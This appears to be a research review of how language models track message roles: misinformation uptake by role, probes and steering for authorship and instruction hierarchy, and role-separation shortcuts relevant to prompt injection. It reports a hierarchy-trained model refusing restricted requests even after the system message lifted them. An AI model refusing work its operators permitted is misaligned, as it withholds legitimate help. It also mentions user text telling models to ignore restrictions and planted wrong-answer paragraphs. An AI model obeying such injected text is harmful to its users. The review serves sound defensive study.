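Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, gave models multiple-choice questions and a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. The paragraph always came between the question and the final request, in either a user or an assistant message. The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without the paragraph. The table gives the share of these questions on which the model switched to the paragraph's answer, averaged here over three sets of questions.

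| Model | Base, assistant | Base, user | Tuned, assistant | Tuned, user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.2% | 54.1% | 46.1% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 50.3% | 77.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 61.8% | 55.9% | 74.4% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.7% | 54.5% | 73.8% | 70.7% |

Instruction tuning shifted all four models towards the user's paragraph. Before tuning, they all followed the assistant's paragraph more often than the user's. Afterwards, three followed the user's more often, while Qwen2.5-7B still favoured the assistant's, but by 3.1 points instead of 11.2. GPT-4o also favoured the user's paragraph, by 61.8% to 45.0%.

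The comparison between base and tuned models is inexact because Han and colleagues had to invent plain-text role labels for the base models. The user condition also contained three user messages in a row, which is unusual in a chat. And they instructed the model in the system message to answer "based on the document", so some of what they call susceptibility is the model following instructions. When they told GPT-4o to use its own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, its susceptibility rate fell by 69% in relative terms on one set of questions, but the open models' rates hardly changed.

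Chen and colleagues found that models rejected errors more often when the errors came from outside, while Han and colleagues found that tuned models believed the user more. This apparent disagreement may come from the instructions, which told models to check claims in one study and to rely on a document in the other. Tuning may make models respond more to outside messages in whatever way they are instructed to.

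### What a probe can show

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model represents the source of a text and ignores it, or never represents it at all. To find out, researchers run the model on many prompts whose sources they know, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe on them. A common probe for two sources computes:

$$P(\text{user} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Researchers then test the probe on new prompts.

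A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In the support-email example, a probe could probably detect whether an email is in French, even if the language never affects the label. Researchers test for use by changing the activations along a direction such as $w$ and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks the information. Chen and colleagues trained one to predict whether Qwen2.5-72B would correct the planted error, and it was right 57.3% of the time, no better than always guessing the more common outcome. But they had only 30 problems in five conditions, and they used only the average of the final layer's activations, so the information could have been elsewhere in the network.

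### Models that mark their own messages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same short descriptions in assistant, user and system messages. The models had not written any of them, so "own" here means only that the text is in the assistant role. For each layer, they compared the distances between the three sets of activations:

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

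$D_{US}$ is the distance between the user and system versions, $D_{AU}$ is the distance between the assistant and user versions, and $D_{AS}$ is the distance between the assistant and system versions. If the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from both, $R_A$ is 0.25. Li and colleagues counted a layer as carrying the signal if the assistant version stood out most in at least 80% of new texts. A model needed such a layer beyond the first third of the network.

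They also asked each model who had written the message. A model counted as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 points more often for assistant messages than for the others.

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Signal and recognition | Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-5.3-Flash, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-9B, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B |
| Signal only | GLM-4.6V-Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, phi-4, Granite-4.1-30B, Granite-4.2-30B |
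| Neither | Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B, Seed-OSS-36B, OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Apertus-8B, Moonlight-16B, MiMo-7B-RL, MiMo-VL-7B, ERNIE-4.5-21B |

No model recognised its own messages without the signal, a pattern with a 0.004 probability of arising by chance. Recognition varied widely between models. With reasoning, gpt-oss-120b attributed 97% of its own messages and none of the others to itself, while EXAONE attributed only 17% of its own and at most 5% of the others to itself.

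Qwen3.5-27B's lack of the signal fits Ni's finding that an earlier correct answer helped this model about equally in an assistant message and in a user message. But whether a model shows the signal can depend on the conversation. In the main test, the message came first, which is unusual for an assistant message. When the message instead answered a user's request, Gemma-4-31B showed the signal and recognised its own messages.

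### Removing and creating a claim of authorship

To test whether recognition depends on the signal, Li and colleagues found eight directions per layer along which the assistant and user versions differed most. They then replaced a message's values along those directions with the values from the other version:

$$x' = x + (yB - xB)B^{\top}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $y$ is the activation for the same text in the other role, and $B$ contains the eight directions. Everything else in $x$ stays the same. The last two columns show how much of the original gap between the roles the edits closed.

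| Model | Says "you", assistant text | Says "you", user text | Signal removed from assistant text | Signal added to user text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% |
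| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% |

Removing the signal almost eliminated the claim of authorship in every case. Random edits had much smaller effects in most models, though in MiMo they closed 36% of the gap. The models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about the text's content, so the messages remained readable after the edits.

The signal also affected how models played a game that included no question about authorship. In one message, the writer said they had picked a secret number, and the model had to work out whether to guess it or let the user guess. Removing the signal reversed gpt-oss-120b's role in every game. Other results were uneven, and 5 of the 18 edits in valid tests changed nothing. For example, removing the signal did not change how Qwen3.8-27B played without reasoning, even though the same edit eliminated its claim of authorship.

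In some models, much of the signal about who wrote a message comes from the chat template. All seven models that recognised their own messages have templates that add formatting to earlier assistant messages, such as an empty reasoning block. When Li and colleagues omitted this block for Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, the rate at which it claimed authorship fell from 79% to 10%. With reasoning, the rate was still 63%. Hiding the extra tokens from the gpt-oss models had a smaller effect.

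Li and colleagues suggest that models develop the signal when they train as agents, because agents have to distinguish their own actions from other text. They point out that Qwen3.8-27B has the signal, while Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which have the same architecture, do not. But the older models' templates don't add the empty block, so training may not explain the whole difference. Running all three models with the same template would help separate the causes.

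### Reading a conflict between system and user

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) extended the conflicting prompts from *Control Illusion* and trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token before the reply. The probes predicted which rule the reply would follow, and their performance levelled off by about layer 10.

Zeng also estimated how much each rule contributed, through the attention heads, to the first token of the reply. The system rule contributed at least as much as the user rule in only 6.5% of prompts. When the conflict was between a rule that most professionals supposedly followed and one that few did, the majority's rule contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.0% of prompts. The probes for these social conflicts used different directions from the probes for system-user conflicts.

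Other evidence also suggests that models have separate signals for different kinds of authority. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) tested three families of open models. Removing a direction associated with claims from a "verified source" made the models accept those claims 65 to 80 points less often. Removing a direction associated with the user had a much smaller effect on acceptance of those claims and mainly reduced agreement with the user.

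Zeng tried to make Llama obey the system message by adding a vector, the difference between its average activations in majority conflicts and in system-user conflicts. In the test, one role asked for fewer than 5 words and the other for more than 30. Replies became shorter whichever role had asked for the shorter reply. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction following regardless of role, but the vector may simply have shortened replies. A task in which both instructions required replies of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

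### Models that respect the ranking and models that don't

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as JSON against plain English. They measured the authority of the system message as a difference:

$$\Delta = P(\text{system rule wins}) - P(\text{first rule wins when both are in one user message})$$

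If a model follows the system rule in 40% of conflicts but the first of two user rules in 60%, $\Delta$ is −0.20.

| Group | Model | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Respects the ranking | Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| | Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Little effect | Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| | Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Opposes the ranking | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

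Gemma-3-27B's result is unsurprising, since its template puts system text in the user message. In Gemma 4, authority increased with model size.

The negative scores could come from splitting the rules between messages, rather than from a model giving system text less weight than user text. The conflict condition puts each rule in its own message, while the comparison puts both in one. WhoWins found that splitting two conflicting user instructions between messages made models much less likely to follow the first, and the same effect could produce a negative $\Delta$. A better comparison would put the two rules in separate user messages.

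Even for Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, probes could predict from the activations which rule the model would follow. The best probe, at layer 26, had a balanced accuracy of 97%, a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight. A classifier given only the rules, their order and their wording style reached 80%, because the model usually follows certain rules over others. The 17-point difference is therefore a better measure of what the activations add than the 97% alone. The difference was 20 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 16 for gpt-oss-20b.

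The probes may be detecting the reply the model is about to write rather than a general decision about authority. A model about to write JSON, for example, must represent that plan somewhere. Balp-Straffon and colleagues report, for two models, how well probes trained on one category of rule worked on other categories. The probes averaged only 50% and 56%, which suggests that much of the signal is specific to the kind of rule.

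Steering Llama-3.1-8B worked better than in Zeng's experiment. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of four conflicts and added the average of their directions at layer 12. Compliance with the system rule rose from 13.2% to 53.0%, counting only coherent replies. Two of the eight combinations of conflict and rule order hardly improved. Some replies also passed the scorer in unintended ways, such as using the future tense when the system rule required the present.

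The direction that best separated the two outcomes at that layer raised compliance to only 15.6%, which illustrates why a probe's accuracy doesn't show what the model uses.

### Position and style as cues

Training a model to distinguish roles can instead teach it a shortcut that usually gives the same result. In one test in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a GPT-3.5 model trained on the instruction hierarchy refused restricted requests 99.8% of the time when a user message told it to ignore its restrictions, and 99.2% of the time when the system message lifted them. Before this training, the model was more sensitive to the role, refusing 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. The trained model had apparently learned to refuse whenever it saw wording that removed its restrictions, regardless of role.

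Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. For example, if the system message asked the model to classify a question and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", the right reply was "Hypothetical". But when they swapped the contents of the two messages, the replies hardly changed. The model was identifying instructions by the type of task, whichever message they were in.

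Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem but revealed another. The model followed the system's task reliably when the task came first, but performance on a simplified test fell from 100% to below 50% when the researchers put general remarks before the task. Putting the same remarks after the task usually lowered performance much less.

The remarks changed the content as well as the position, so Wang and colleagues also tried inserting empty tokens. In a third version, they kept the text the same and changed only the position numbers that mark each token's place. Both changes weakened the system instruction's effect more the further it appeared to be from the start of the prompt. The model had learned to give priority to the beginning of the prompt rather than to everything in the system message.

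Wang and colleagues suggest that role markers are a weak cue because they are rare in the text used to train base models, while models already represent the start of a text strongly. Training the marker tokens more directly had limited effects. Adding a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages worked better in most tests, probably because it changes every user token instead of only the markers at the boundary.

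Writing style is another cue. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that style can outweigh the tags in a model's internal representation of roles. Li and colleagues kept style constant by using neutral descriptions with no "I" or "you", so their experiment measures the effect of the template alone. That effect could be weaker in real conversations, where a message may be written in the style of a different role.
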